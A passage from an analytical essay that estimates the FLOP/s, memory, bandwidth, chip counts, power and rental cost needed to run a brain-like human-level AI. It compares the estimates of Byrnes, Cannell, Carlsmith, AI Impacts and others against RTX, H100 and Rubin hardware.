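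For each of these events he allows one FLOP, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He cites a model in which the synapses and dendrites of a pyramidal cell do little more than combine signals with the logical operations AND and OR, which might take much less than one FLOP per spike. He suspects that they do other things as well. The top of his range is then:

10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

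Byrnes then divides the range by perhaps 100, because he expects efficient code that doesn't simulate neurons to need less computation. That would lower it to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. He acknowledges that he has no justification for the factor, and he doesn't base his conclusion on the lower range, but he uses the possible reduction as a reason to call 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

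Whether 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is conservative depends heavily on that discount. The calculation covers only the transmission of spikes. Computing when neurons fire would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with Izhikevich's model, ten times the entire estimate, although the simplest models need only 10¹³. Byrnes considers continual learning essential to a real AGI, but guesses that the extra bookkeeping it requires matters for less than 1 percent of spikes through synapses, partly because he thinks the cortex changes only where something unexpected happens. If he is wrong about the discount and learning takes a lot of computation, 10¹⁴ could easily be too low.

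Cannell raised a different objection in the comments. He agrees that 10¹⁴ is a good estimate of the brain's synaptic operations, but points out that they are sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbors and few neurons are active at once. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying full grids of numbers. To run a brain-like circuit in that form, a chip would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and process them too. Cannell estimated that this takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, from 10¹⁵ mostly empty connections updated 100 times a second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he gives the equivalent as perhaps 10¹⁶. The objection is serious if the AI has to keep the brain's wiring, but Byrnes expects the programmers to keep only the algorithm.

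### Do the analogies carry over?

Byrnes supports his discount with the examples of the pocket calculator and the Super Nintendo. The PC that struggled to emulate the console perfectly had 120 times the clock rate of the PCs that emulated it well enough to play. That ratio happens to be close to his discount factor of 100.

These examples show that copying a machine's low-level behavior can take vastly more computation than doing its job. But they don't show whether counting one FLOP per spike through a synapse is a low-level copy. That count already leaves out the ion channels, the chemistry and the shape of the cell. It is about what an ordinary artificial neural network needs to process one connection, and such a network stores what it has learned in its connections. If the brain's synapses play the same role, the estimate may already include most of the reduction Byrnes has in mind. If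 thousands of synapses are there mainly to make up for noise and slow signals, the true figure could be far below the estimate.

The calculator is also an extreme case, because the laptop has a built-in circuit for multiplication, while no chip has one for planning an experiment or noticing that a theory is wrong. The console is a fairer comparison, and even the crude imitation of it ran on a faster processor than the original. This was partly because the PC had to run the console's own programs, a constraint that a newly written AI would not have.

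Carlsmith similarly warns that the overestimate for the V100 is obvious only to someone who knows how the chip works. Anyone else couldn't tell whether to divide the estimate by 10 or by 100,000, and a model that left out something important could give too low a number. The analogies make a discount plausible, but they don't show how large it should be.

### What odds does Byrnes give?

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper bound. He gave an 85 percent chance to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed.

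The second claim allows for ten more years of hardware progress and a fivefold slowdown, yet it adds only 10 percentage points to Byrnes's confidence. Most of his remaining doubt must therefore be about large errors. He lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, starting with the most likely. Researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a huge amount of computation, and compensate with brute force. He or everyone else might have overlooked a problem. His argument about memory might be confused. Or researchers might settle on a needlessly complicated algorithm of which only a small part is useful, though he expects somebody to find and remove the waste within a few years.

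Byrnes lowered his odds slightly before publication, after Cannell criticized a draft. In June 2024 he added two corrections about memory but left the odds unchanged. He raised his upper limit on the information an adult brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized thousands of books. He also acknowledged that a system may need far more storage capacity while learning than it ends up using.

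In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to run a human-level AGI at human speed and to train it from scratch. He bases this largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and refers readers to the 2023 article for part of the reasoning. This claim is stronger than his earlier one, but he offers no new evidence about the computing power needed to run the system.

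### Yudkowsky's much lower figure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested much lower figures than Byrnes. He told the researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. A 286 executes at most a few million instructions per second, tens of millions of times less than Byrnes's upper bound. Yudkowsky also said that people might eventually write such a program for a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work.

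Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim. He found it plausible that processing vision alone would overwhelm the 286. Modest video, at 640 by 480 pixels and ten frames per second, contains about three million pixels per second, and a single instruction for each would use the whole processor. The 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work. The 1995 computer is harder to rule out, but Moravec estimates that efficient programs would need 10⁹ instructions per second to do the retina's work alone, which is more than such a machine could manage.

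Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect savings. Neurons can perform only about 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion. Some calculations take far fewer operations when each step can use the result of the one before, so a designer who can use long chains of steps should need fewer operations in total. Cannell replies that a chip running one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of its circuits idle, and that the best AI systems are massively parallel, like the brain. This is a good point about using chips efficiently, but it doesn't refute the claim that some mental tasks could take fewer operations. Yudkowsky, however, offers no way to estimate how many fewer.

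Yudkowsky argues that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Even if he is right, most of that inefficiency is in how neurons use energy. Better hardware could remove it without reducing the number of operations an AI has to perform.

### Reasons to expect a higher figure

People may be worse than evolution at designing minds. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, allowed for this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra raised Carlsmith's median of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s tenfold, to 10¹⁶, assuming that an artificial system would use its computation less efficiently than a brain. The uncertainty around that median covers several orders of magnitude.

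The size of this penalty depends on how much of human intelligence evolution had to fine-tune. If the brain contains a lot of specialized machinery, programmers may need many years to reproduce it, and until then they will use more computation to get the same results. Byrnes expects the essential design to be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome, which holds no more than about a gigabyte of information. He thinks a small team could work out the fine-tuned parts by trial and error. The size of the genome does limit how complicated the design can be, but a simple design can still be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one.

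Forecasters have mostly expected even higher numbers. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked Metaculus users how much computing power human-level intelligence would turn out to need. When Byrnes looked in early 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It had fallen to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ by October 2024 and to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ by February 2025, when the page listed 122 forecasters. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹⁹, a factor of nearly 100,000.

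This forecast is weak evidence about a brain-like AI because its question covers systems that achieve human parity by any route. Those include a full emulation of a brain and a huge language model that relies on brute force, either of which could need far more computing power than an efficient algorithm. Byrnes found only one commenter, Aguirre, who gave a specific argument for such high numbers, and it was the argument from Landauer's limit. The forecast also gives almost a 5 percent chance to more than 10²⁶ FLOP/s, which is over 10,000 times the highest ceiling that the brain's energy supply allows and makes sense for a wasteful emulation but not for a mature program.

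### Would better algorithms close the gap?

Cotra's penalty need not be permanent, because AI programs have become steadily more efficient. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019, training a program to label photographs as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold drop each year.

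Both figures are for training. Progress in running a finished program can be much slower, as chess suggests. A program using the algorithms of Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, an improvement of only about 20 percent a year over 21 years. Training gains can also raise or lower the computation needed to run a model, since developers can choose to train a small model for longer and then run it with less computation.

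A tenfold penalty would disappear in a little over two years if algorithms improved at the rate for language models, in more than four years at the rate for image classifiers, and in about 13 years at the rate for chess. Byrnes's estimate is for an AGI three years after the method becomes widely known, so the penalty would be gone by then only at the language-model rate.

These trends may not apply to an algorithm that nobody has written yet. They measure how quickly many researchers improved particular kinds of program, and Byrnes notes that even two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer, show different relationships between computation and performance. The first brain-like AI might be so inefficient that programmers could speed it up a thousandfold in a year, or it might borrow so much from the brain that few easy savings remained. The trends give a rate of improvement,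 but estimating the FLOP/s required also takes a starting point, which we won't have until somebody builds the first version.

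## Does memory limit one copy more than arithmetic does?

A chip has to fetch data from memory before using it, so reducing the number of operations doesn't help if the data arrive late. Chips have become far faster at arithmetic than at fetching. The RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but reads about 10¹² bytes per second. A weight stored in 8 bits occupies one byte, so the card could do about 83 operations in the time it takes to fetch one weight. Cannell puts the ratio at about 1,000 for the low-precision arithmetic of 2022 graphics chips.

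The von Neumann computer design keeps memory and processor apart, so the speed of moving data between them can limit computation. This limit is called the von Neumann bottleneck. The brain largely avoids it, because a synapse stores a connection strength and applies it in the same place.

### Storing weights and fetching them

An AI needs enough memory to hold its weights and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, to use them on time. Each requirement gives a number of cards:

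cards for storage = bytes stored ÷ memory per card

cards for fetching = bytes read per second ÷ bandwidth per card

The AI needs enough graphics cards to store its weights and to read them as often as it uses them. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read all of it about 42 times a second. If an AI uses its average weight less often than that, storage is a tighter limit than reading speed.

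Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese language model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 117 RTX 4090s at one byte per weight. Reading text at a person's pace of 5.3 tokens per second, it uses 104 billion weights per token, which takes about half of one card's memory bandwidth and 1.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Even if the model wrote hidden reasoning at 170 tokens per second, 18 cards would have enough bandwidth. Someone running a single copy would therefore be buying the cards almost entirely for their memory capacity.

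Whether the same would be true of a brain-like AI depends on how much it has to store. Byrnes's and Cannell's estimates of that differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

### Byrnes's 10 gigabytes

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores about 10 GB of learned information. He starts with GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. He guesses that they could be compressed to 100 GB with little loss, and that the result would still contain 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge as any person has. A person's share would therefore take up 1 GB. He assumes this kind of knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store 10 GB.

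As a check, he points out that a brain permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seems to him too high if anything. He also doubts that vision, speech or movement could add hundreds of gigabytes, because he believes programs that do these things at least decently can fit in less than one gigabyte each.

On these figures, one RTX 4090 could hold everything the AI knows and read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes has no tight argument that this is fast enough for human-speed thinking, but he thinks it very likely is. Neurons can take only about 100 sequential steps a second, which somewhat supports his view.

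The weakest step is the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person. If it knew only as much as a person, the same calculation would give 1,000 GB, which would fill 42 cards. One commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, since nobody had shown that a 2022 language model stored everything needed for human-level language. Cannell also found the guess implausible, because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's distinctive strength is working out how to do things they don't already know how to do. He thinks this ability depends mostly on how the brain learns and little on how much it stores.

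Byrnes's revised limit of 100 GB allows for memories like Kim Peek's. Byrnes estimates that the text of the 9,000 or more books Peek reportedly memorized would compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes says the revision matters little to his conclusion, because he had already allowed for error.

Memory does matter for the RTX 4090, though. Storing 100 GB would take five of these cards, and a single card could read that much only 10 times a second. A gaming PC could keep most of the data in its main memory, but the card can reach that memory only through a much slower connection. Keeping the data there would work if the AI needed only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

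Byrnes thinks people search only part of their memory at any moment. He imagines Bob looking at a painting and failing to see what it resembles until Alice mentions a drawing she made in eighth grade. If Bob's brain compared everything he saw with everything he remembered, he wouldn't need the hint. This argument is reasonable for memories of events, but it's less clear that it applies to skills such as seeing and speaking, which people use constantly.

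The AI must also store its current state, such as what it is thinking about and which connections it has recently used. Byrnes expects this to take little memory because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, which is most of the card's memory and twice his original estimate for everything the brain has learned. He could still be right if the program doesn't need a separate record for every neuron.

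### Cannell's 100 cards

Cannell replied that the amount of information in a brain is a poor indicator of the size of the circuit needed to use it. Simulating each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second requires reading a synapse's strength from memory. At one byte per operation, the graphics cards have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which takes the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

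Graphics cards usually avoid this problem by applying each fetched weight to many inputs. A single copy of a brain-like circuit has only one set of inputs at a time, so Cannell thinks the card's advertised arithmetic speed is useless in that case.

The figure of 100 cards covers only fetching the synapse strengths, not storing them. At one byte each, the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses take 100 terabytes (TB), or 100,000 GB. Cannell's 100 cards could hold only 2.4 TB, and storing all the strengths would take nearly 4,200 cards. The table assumes that Byrnes's AI reads everything it has stored 100 times a second.

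| Estimate | Bytes stored | RTX 4090s for storage | Bytes read per second | RTX 4090s for fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 TB | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 upper limit | 100 GB | 5 | 10 TB | 10 |
| Cannell | 100 TB | 4,167 | 100 TB | 100 |

Arithmetic at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes just over one card running at its peak rate, so memory is a much tighter limit than arithmetic if the program has to store every synapse. On Byrnes's original figures, the two limits are about equal.

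They are equal only if the program uses each byte about 100 times per fetch, since his AI performs up to 10¹⁴ operations per second on 10¹² bytes. Some networks reuse weights this way, such as an image classifier that can apply one edge detector to every part of a picture. But a language model writing for one user mostly applies each active weight once per token, so it would leave nearly all of the card's arithmetic capacity idle.

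Sparse wiring makes the memory problem worse. If the program filled in the missing connections with zeros, storing Cannell's 10¹⁵ connections at one byte each would take about 42,000 cards. A program can leave out the zeros, but then it has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, more than four times the 8 bits that store a synapse's strength, although a program could use shorter labels for connections between neighbors.

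### Could a smaller circuit do the same work?

Cannell argues that circuits that save computation are never compact. For example, some programs store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network and have to use every weight to find the color of a single point. A program that stores the scene in a large table can look up the same point in a few steps. By this argument, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would greatly increase the arithmetic needed to use it.

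The trade-off is real, but an engineer using graphics cards wouldn't have to make the same choice as evolution did. Cannell himself says that synapses use few of the brain's resources, while language models on graphics chips are short of memory. A card that can do 83 operations for every byte it fetches has spare arithmetic capacity, so it may be worth doing many more operations to save memory. How much memory this could save depends on the algorithm, which nobody has yet.

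Byrnes gives several reasons why a brain might use 100 trillion synapses to store so little. Hundreds of thousands of small columns in the visual cortex each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the image, while a program can store one detector and use it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18 percent of the neocortex, so this explains only part of the difference. More generally, synapses calculate as well as store information, so if the brain uses one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to do so.

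Another commenter, AI_WAIFU, suggested that the extra synapses help the brain learn from less data and compensate for noisy, dying neurons and a small energy supply. A computer wouldn't need protection against dying neurons, but a brain-like AI would still need to learn from little data.

### How much can one synapse store?

The study that found at least 4.7 bits per synapse implies that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths. If all 10¹⁴ synapses stored that much, the brain could hold about 59 TB. Byrnes's original estimate works out to 0.001 bits per synapse, and his revised limit to 0.008.

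These figures are compatible. The 4.7-bit figure measures how many different strengths a synapse can have, whereas Byrnes estimates how much useful information would remain after removing every duplicate. A thousand synapses that each store 4.7 bits may all store the same 4.7 bits.

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates the brain's memory at 10 to 100 TB, or about 1 to 8 bits for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. At 2015 prices, disks with that capacity cost $300 to $3,000. But disks are far too slow to supply a chip with every weight many times a second, and providing the same capacity in fast memory would take 417 to 4,167 RTX 4090s. Byrnes lists a memory requirement of 10 to 100 TB among the most plausible ways his conclusion could be wrong.

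Learning is probably the best reason to expect that a brain-like AI would need well over 10 GB of memory. Byrnes came to think that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. This would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Developers can remove the spare capacity from an ordinary AI after training, but a brain-like AI that learns while it runs would have to keep it.

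If Byrnes is right that the program would rarely need these background possibilities, they add little to the bandwidth but still take up storage. Cheap disks might be fast enough for data the program rarely reads, so a home computer could perhaps combine a fast card with several terabytes of slow storage. Nobody has shown that a brain-like learning algorithm could work that way.

### Sharing one set of weights

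Companies that run language models reduce the memory reads needed for each user or copy by batching. The chip fetches a shared weight once, applies it to the text of every user in the batch, and then fetches the next one.

Suppose an AI has 10 GB of weights and uses each one 100 times a second, with one multiplication and one addition each time. A single copy would use all of an RTX 4090's memory bandwidth but only 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 2.4 percent of the card's arithmetic capacity. Batching could let the same card run about 40 copies at the same speed. The shared weights would leave 14 GB of the card's memory free, or about 350 MB for each copy's own thoughts and recent memories.

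This works only while the copies have the same weights. If the copies keep learning from their own experiences, their weights diverge, and the card can't use the weights it reads for one copy to run another. The card could then store only two complete copies, and each would run at half speed because they would share the bandwidth.

Programmers might keep part of the benefit by storing one shared set of weights and a separate list of changes for each copy. If a copy changed 1 percent of its weights, the new values would take 100 megabytes, plus some space to record where they belong, and 40 copies could still fit. Byrnes believes that the cortex changes only where something surprises it, which could keep these lists short, but the changes would accumulate over years of work. The copies could also pool what they learn in one shared set of weights, although their memories would then no longer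 be entirely separate. If neither approach works, a data center loses much of its cost advantage over a home computer.

### Avoiding storage or fetching

A program can sometimes do extra arithmetic to avoid storing data. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex simulated the macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on a single graphics card. Their program regenerates the connections whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them, according to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*. CerebroSim can do the same.

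Simulating one second of activity took 7.7 to 8.4 minutes, depending on the state of the network. The faster run took 35 percent less time than an earlier supercomputer simulation. The Golosio team's network had about the same number of neurons and synapses and took about 15 seconds on 32 chips, or 480 chip-seconds. Knight and Nowotny's single card took 462 to 504 chip-seconds. The two projects used different chips, so this is only a rough comparison, but regenerating the connections doesn't seem to have added much time.

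A program can regenerate random wiring instead of storing it, but it can't regenerate what a person has learned, so a brain-like AI would have to store at least that information. If Byrnes is right that learned information takes up no more than 100 GB, a program could in principle store it and regenerate any wiring that doesn't depend on experience. But if every synapse has its own learned strength, regeneration saves no memory.

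Another option is to build the weights permanently into the chip, so it doesn't have to fetch them. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with an 8-billion-weight language model wired into it. It reportedly produces about 10,000 tokens per second for one user, around ten times as fast as a graphics chip running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. At that speed it applies a weight about 8 × 10¹³ times a second, close to Cannell's 10¹⁴ synaptic operations. But it would take 12,500 such chips to hold a weight for each of 10¹⁴ synapses.

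Wright and colleagues want to go much further, with blocks of patterned glass or other materials that do the calculation physically as light or current passes through. They argue that human-level AI may need 10¹⁵ weights or more, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons are more complex than artificial ones. This estimate has the same weakness as Cannell's, since a program may need far fewer weights than the brain has synapses.

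Permanent weights also can't be updated, so they wouldn't work for most of an AI that has to keep learning. Chips that combine calculation with rewritable memory would suit it better, but according to Wright and colleagues, the largest ones built from grids of adjustable resistors hold fewer than 10⁸ weights. At that size, storing 10¹⁴ weights would take more than a million chips.

### Passing signals between chips

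Once an AI is too large for one card, the cards have to exchange signals as well as fetch weights. Slow communication between chips was one of the main reasons the Fudan simulation ran 65 times slower than a real brain. FLOP/s doesn't measure communication, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers by how fast they search a huge random network. The computer starts at one point and follows the links, or edges, outward until it has reached every connected point.

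In the brain, AI Impacts counts each synapse as an edge and each spike that crosses it as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The number of signals in AI Impacts' estimate is the same quantity as Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. That number is therefore not independent of the estimates based on computation, although AI Impacts describes its estimate as relatively independent of them. The estimate adds a way to compare the number with how fast real computers pass signals.

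The comparison assumes that following a link in the benchmark is as hard as delivering a spike. A brain has thousands of connections per neuron, while the benchmark's networks average 32 links per point. AI Impacts expects this to make only a small difference, because the time for a search depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain may be easier to handle in that more of its connections are local, so a computer could keep neighboring neurons on the same chip. The estimate also leaves out communication inside neurons.

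TEPS can be converted to FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a computer. The supercomputer Fugaku reached 2.04 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, according to Graph500, and performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is roughly 2,000 FLOPs for each edge it can traverse. At that ratio, the brain's range in TEPS converts to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The answer depends on which computer is used to convert traversed edges per second (TEPS) to FLOP/s. In November 2025, NVIDIA set a Graph500 record of 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS with 8,192 H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s, so the system can do about 20,000 FLOPs for every edge it traverses. Using that ratio raises the estimated range for the brain tenfold. The result is an estimate of how large a computer you would need to buy to get enough communication, but it is poor evidence of how much arithmetic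 the brain does, because much of that computer's arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

### The $100-an-hour forecast

AI Impacts calculated in 2015 that matching the brain's level of communication would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. This was based on a price of $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, including energy and the cost of hardware spread over five years. Buying the hardware outright would have cost $200 million to $7 billion. Sequoia, the fastest computer on the November 2014 Graph500 list, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range. The 2025 record is 17 times as high and well inside the range, but the network in that run had 35 trillion links, at most about a fifth of the number of synapses AI Impacts assumes.

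AI Impacts expected the price of TEPS to fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, the hourly cost would drop below $100 in about seven years for the low estimate and 13 or 14 years for the high one, which means between roughly 2022 and 2029. By late 2025, it would have fallen to about $15 to $540.

Prices for large machines seem to have fallen more slowly. In 2023, Byrnes noted that eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100, rented for less than $10 an hour. Even if each H100 rented for only $1.25 an hour, the record-setting machine would cost about $10,000 an hour, or 2.5 cents for each billion TEPS. The brain's range would then cost about $450 to $16,000 an hour, roughly 30 times the forecast. The low-end cost did not fall to the predicted level on time, and the high-end cost would have to fall another 160-fold by 2029. Rental prices include the owner's profit, which AI Impacts'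 2015 figure may not, but profit is unlikely to explain a 30-fold difference.

Small machines do much better. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks computers by energy efficiency, a single-node Chinese prototype reached 1.06 × 10¹² traversed edges per second (TEPS) on 167 watts. Seventeen such machines would match the low estimate for the brain on less than 3 kilowatts, probably for under $100 an hour. But the prototype searched a network of about a billion points, with roughly a ten-thousandth as many links as the brain has synapses.

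Spreading a network over many machines can greatly increase the power it uses. The Japanese supercomputer TSUBAME4.0, using 128 nodes to run a network with twice as many points, was five times as fast as the Chinese prototype but drew about 2,400 times as much power. Differences in chips and software probably explain part of that gap. A brain-like AI that fit on a few cards in one computer would avoid most of this extra power use, but one that had to store 100 TB could not.

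## How many graphics cards and watts would one copy need at human speed?

At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one copy would need two or three H100s, which are NVIDIA data-center chips. They would rent for about $7 an hour and draw about 3 kilowatts, roughly 160 times as much power as a brain. These figures assume that the AI fits in the chips' memory and keeps them fairly busy. They also depend heavily on the type of chip and the precision of the arithmetic.

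### Three current chips

Byrnes based his estimate on the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022. Its successor, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. The H100 is an older data-center chip that many companies still rent out. NVIDIA's newest data-center chip, Rubin, comes in racks of 72. By December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or about 72,000 chips, a month, according to 박's (2026) *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

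| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, 32-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak FLOP/s, 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Watts | 575 | 700 | About 1,800 |

The gaming card is faster than the H100 at 32-bit arithmetic, but at 16 bits the H100 is nearly five times as fast as the gaming card, because NVIDIA designed it for the matrix multiplications that take up most of an AI program's time.

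The 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are "dense" rates, meaning the chip processes every number, including zeros. NVIDIA lists the H100's speeds at these precisions with a feature that doubles them, so the table shows half the listed values. Rubin's bandwidth comes from the product page, where NVIDIA gives a lower figure than the 22 TB/s in its June 2026 datasheet. The 1,800 watts is the power per chip NVIDIA assumed in that datasheet when comparing Rubin with older hardware.

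### Why advertised speeds mislead

The product page for the gaming card, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. This is 16 times the card's 16-bit speed in the table. A factor of eight comes from using 4-bit numbers, and a factor of two comes from a feature called sparsity.

Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if programmers arrange the weights so that two of every four neighbors are zero. The brain's missing connections follow no such pattern and greatly outnumber the real ones, so sparsity could reduce the work that Cannell expects a graphics chip to waste on them by at most a factor of two.

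The speed of the RTX 4090 varies just as much, depending on which rate someone quotes:

| Type of arithmetic on the RTX 4090 | Peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit, with 32-bit totals | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit, with 16-bit totals | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8-bit, with 16-bit totals | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8-bit, with 16-bit totals and sparsity | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The "totals" are the running sums of the chip's multiplication results. Using fewer bits for them can be faster, but it loses small contributions when the chip adds up thousands of numbers. NVIDIA has published conflicting figures for how much speed this gains. In 2022 it listed the same 8-bit speed for 16-bit and 32-bit totals, but in a 2025 comparison that included the same card, it halved the listed speed for 32-bit totals.

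Byrnes used the lowest rate in the table. If 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough, as Carlsmith guesses, the RTX 4090 can do up to eight times as many operations per second as Byrnes assumed. But faster arithmetic doesn't make the card fetch weights any faster. At its 8-bit rate, the card could do about 655 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit weight, compared with 83 at the rate Byrnes used.

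Precision also affects comparisons between old and new chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, puts Rubin at about 3.5 times the speed of NVIDIA's previous generation for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times for 16-bit. One chart in NVIDIA's June datasheet compares Rubin's output using sparsity with an older chip's output without it. Speed also depends on the number format. At 8 bits, Rubin performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on floating-point numbers but only 2.5 × 10¹⁴ on whole numbers, one seventieth as many.

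Real programs also fall short of the chip's peak speed because the chip spends time waiting for data. The calculations below assume 40 percent of peak, which is plausible for well-written programs that mostly multiply large matrices. A program that follows the brain's irregular wiring could reach a much lower share. The CerebroSim brain simulation reached about 1 percent of its computer's peak, and at that level an AI would need 40 times as many chips.

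### Converting FLOP/s into chips

The number of chips needed for arithmetic is:

chips = required FLOP/s ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Suppose one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The H100's peak rate at 16 bits is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and at 40 percent utilization the chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

10¹⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the power for processors, networking and cooling, the total is roughly 1,200 to 1,400 watts. NVIDIA's plans for Rubin include a similar allowance. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt data center to hold 40,000 of the chips, or 2,500 watts for each one. At 1,300 watts per H100, one copy needs:

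2.5 chips × 1,300 watts = 3,250 watts

In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to a transaction index cited in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the copy would cost $6.85 an hour.

The next table repeats this calculation for other estimates. Carlsmith's estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Byrnes's upper bound is 10¹⁴. Sandberg and Bostrom listed 10¹⁸ for a simulation of every neuron's firing and 10²² for one that also tracks the currents inside each cell. All the calculations assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

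| FLOP/s needed | RTX 5090s | H100s | Rubin chips | Watts with H100s | H100 rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 33 | $0.07 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 325 | $0.69 |
| 10¹⁵ | 12 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3,250 | $6.85 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 250 | 63 | 325,000 | $685 |
| 10¹⁸ | 12,000 | 2,500 | 625 | 3.25 million | $6,850 |
| 10²² | 120 million | 25 million | 6.25 million | 32.5 billion | $68.5 million |

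If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, a small business could afford the hardware. Twelve RTX 5090s would cost about $24,000 at their launch price, not counting the computers to hold them. At 10²² FLOP/s, one copy would need 250 times as many H100s as xAI's Colossus had when Zanichelli and colleagues described it, and about as much power as 30 large nuclear reactors produce.

Using 8-bit arithmetic halves the number of RTX 5090s or H100s needed and cuts the number of Rubin chips by more than three quarters. A single RTX 5090 could then do about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, more than Byrnes's upper bound.

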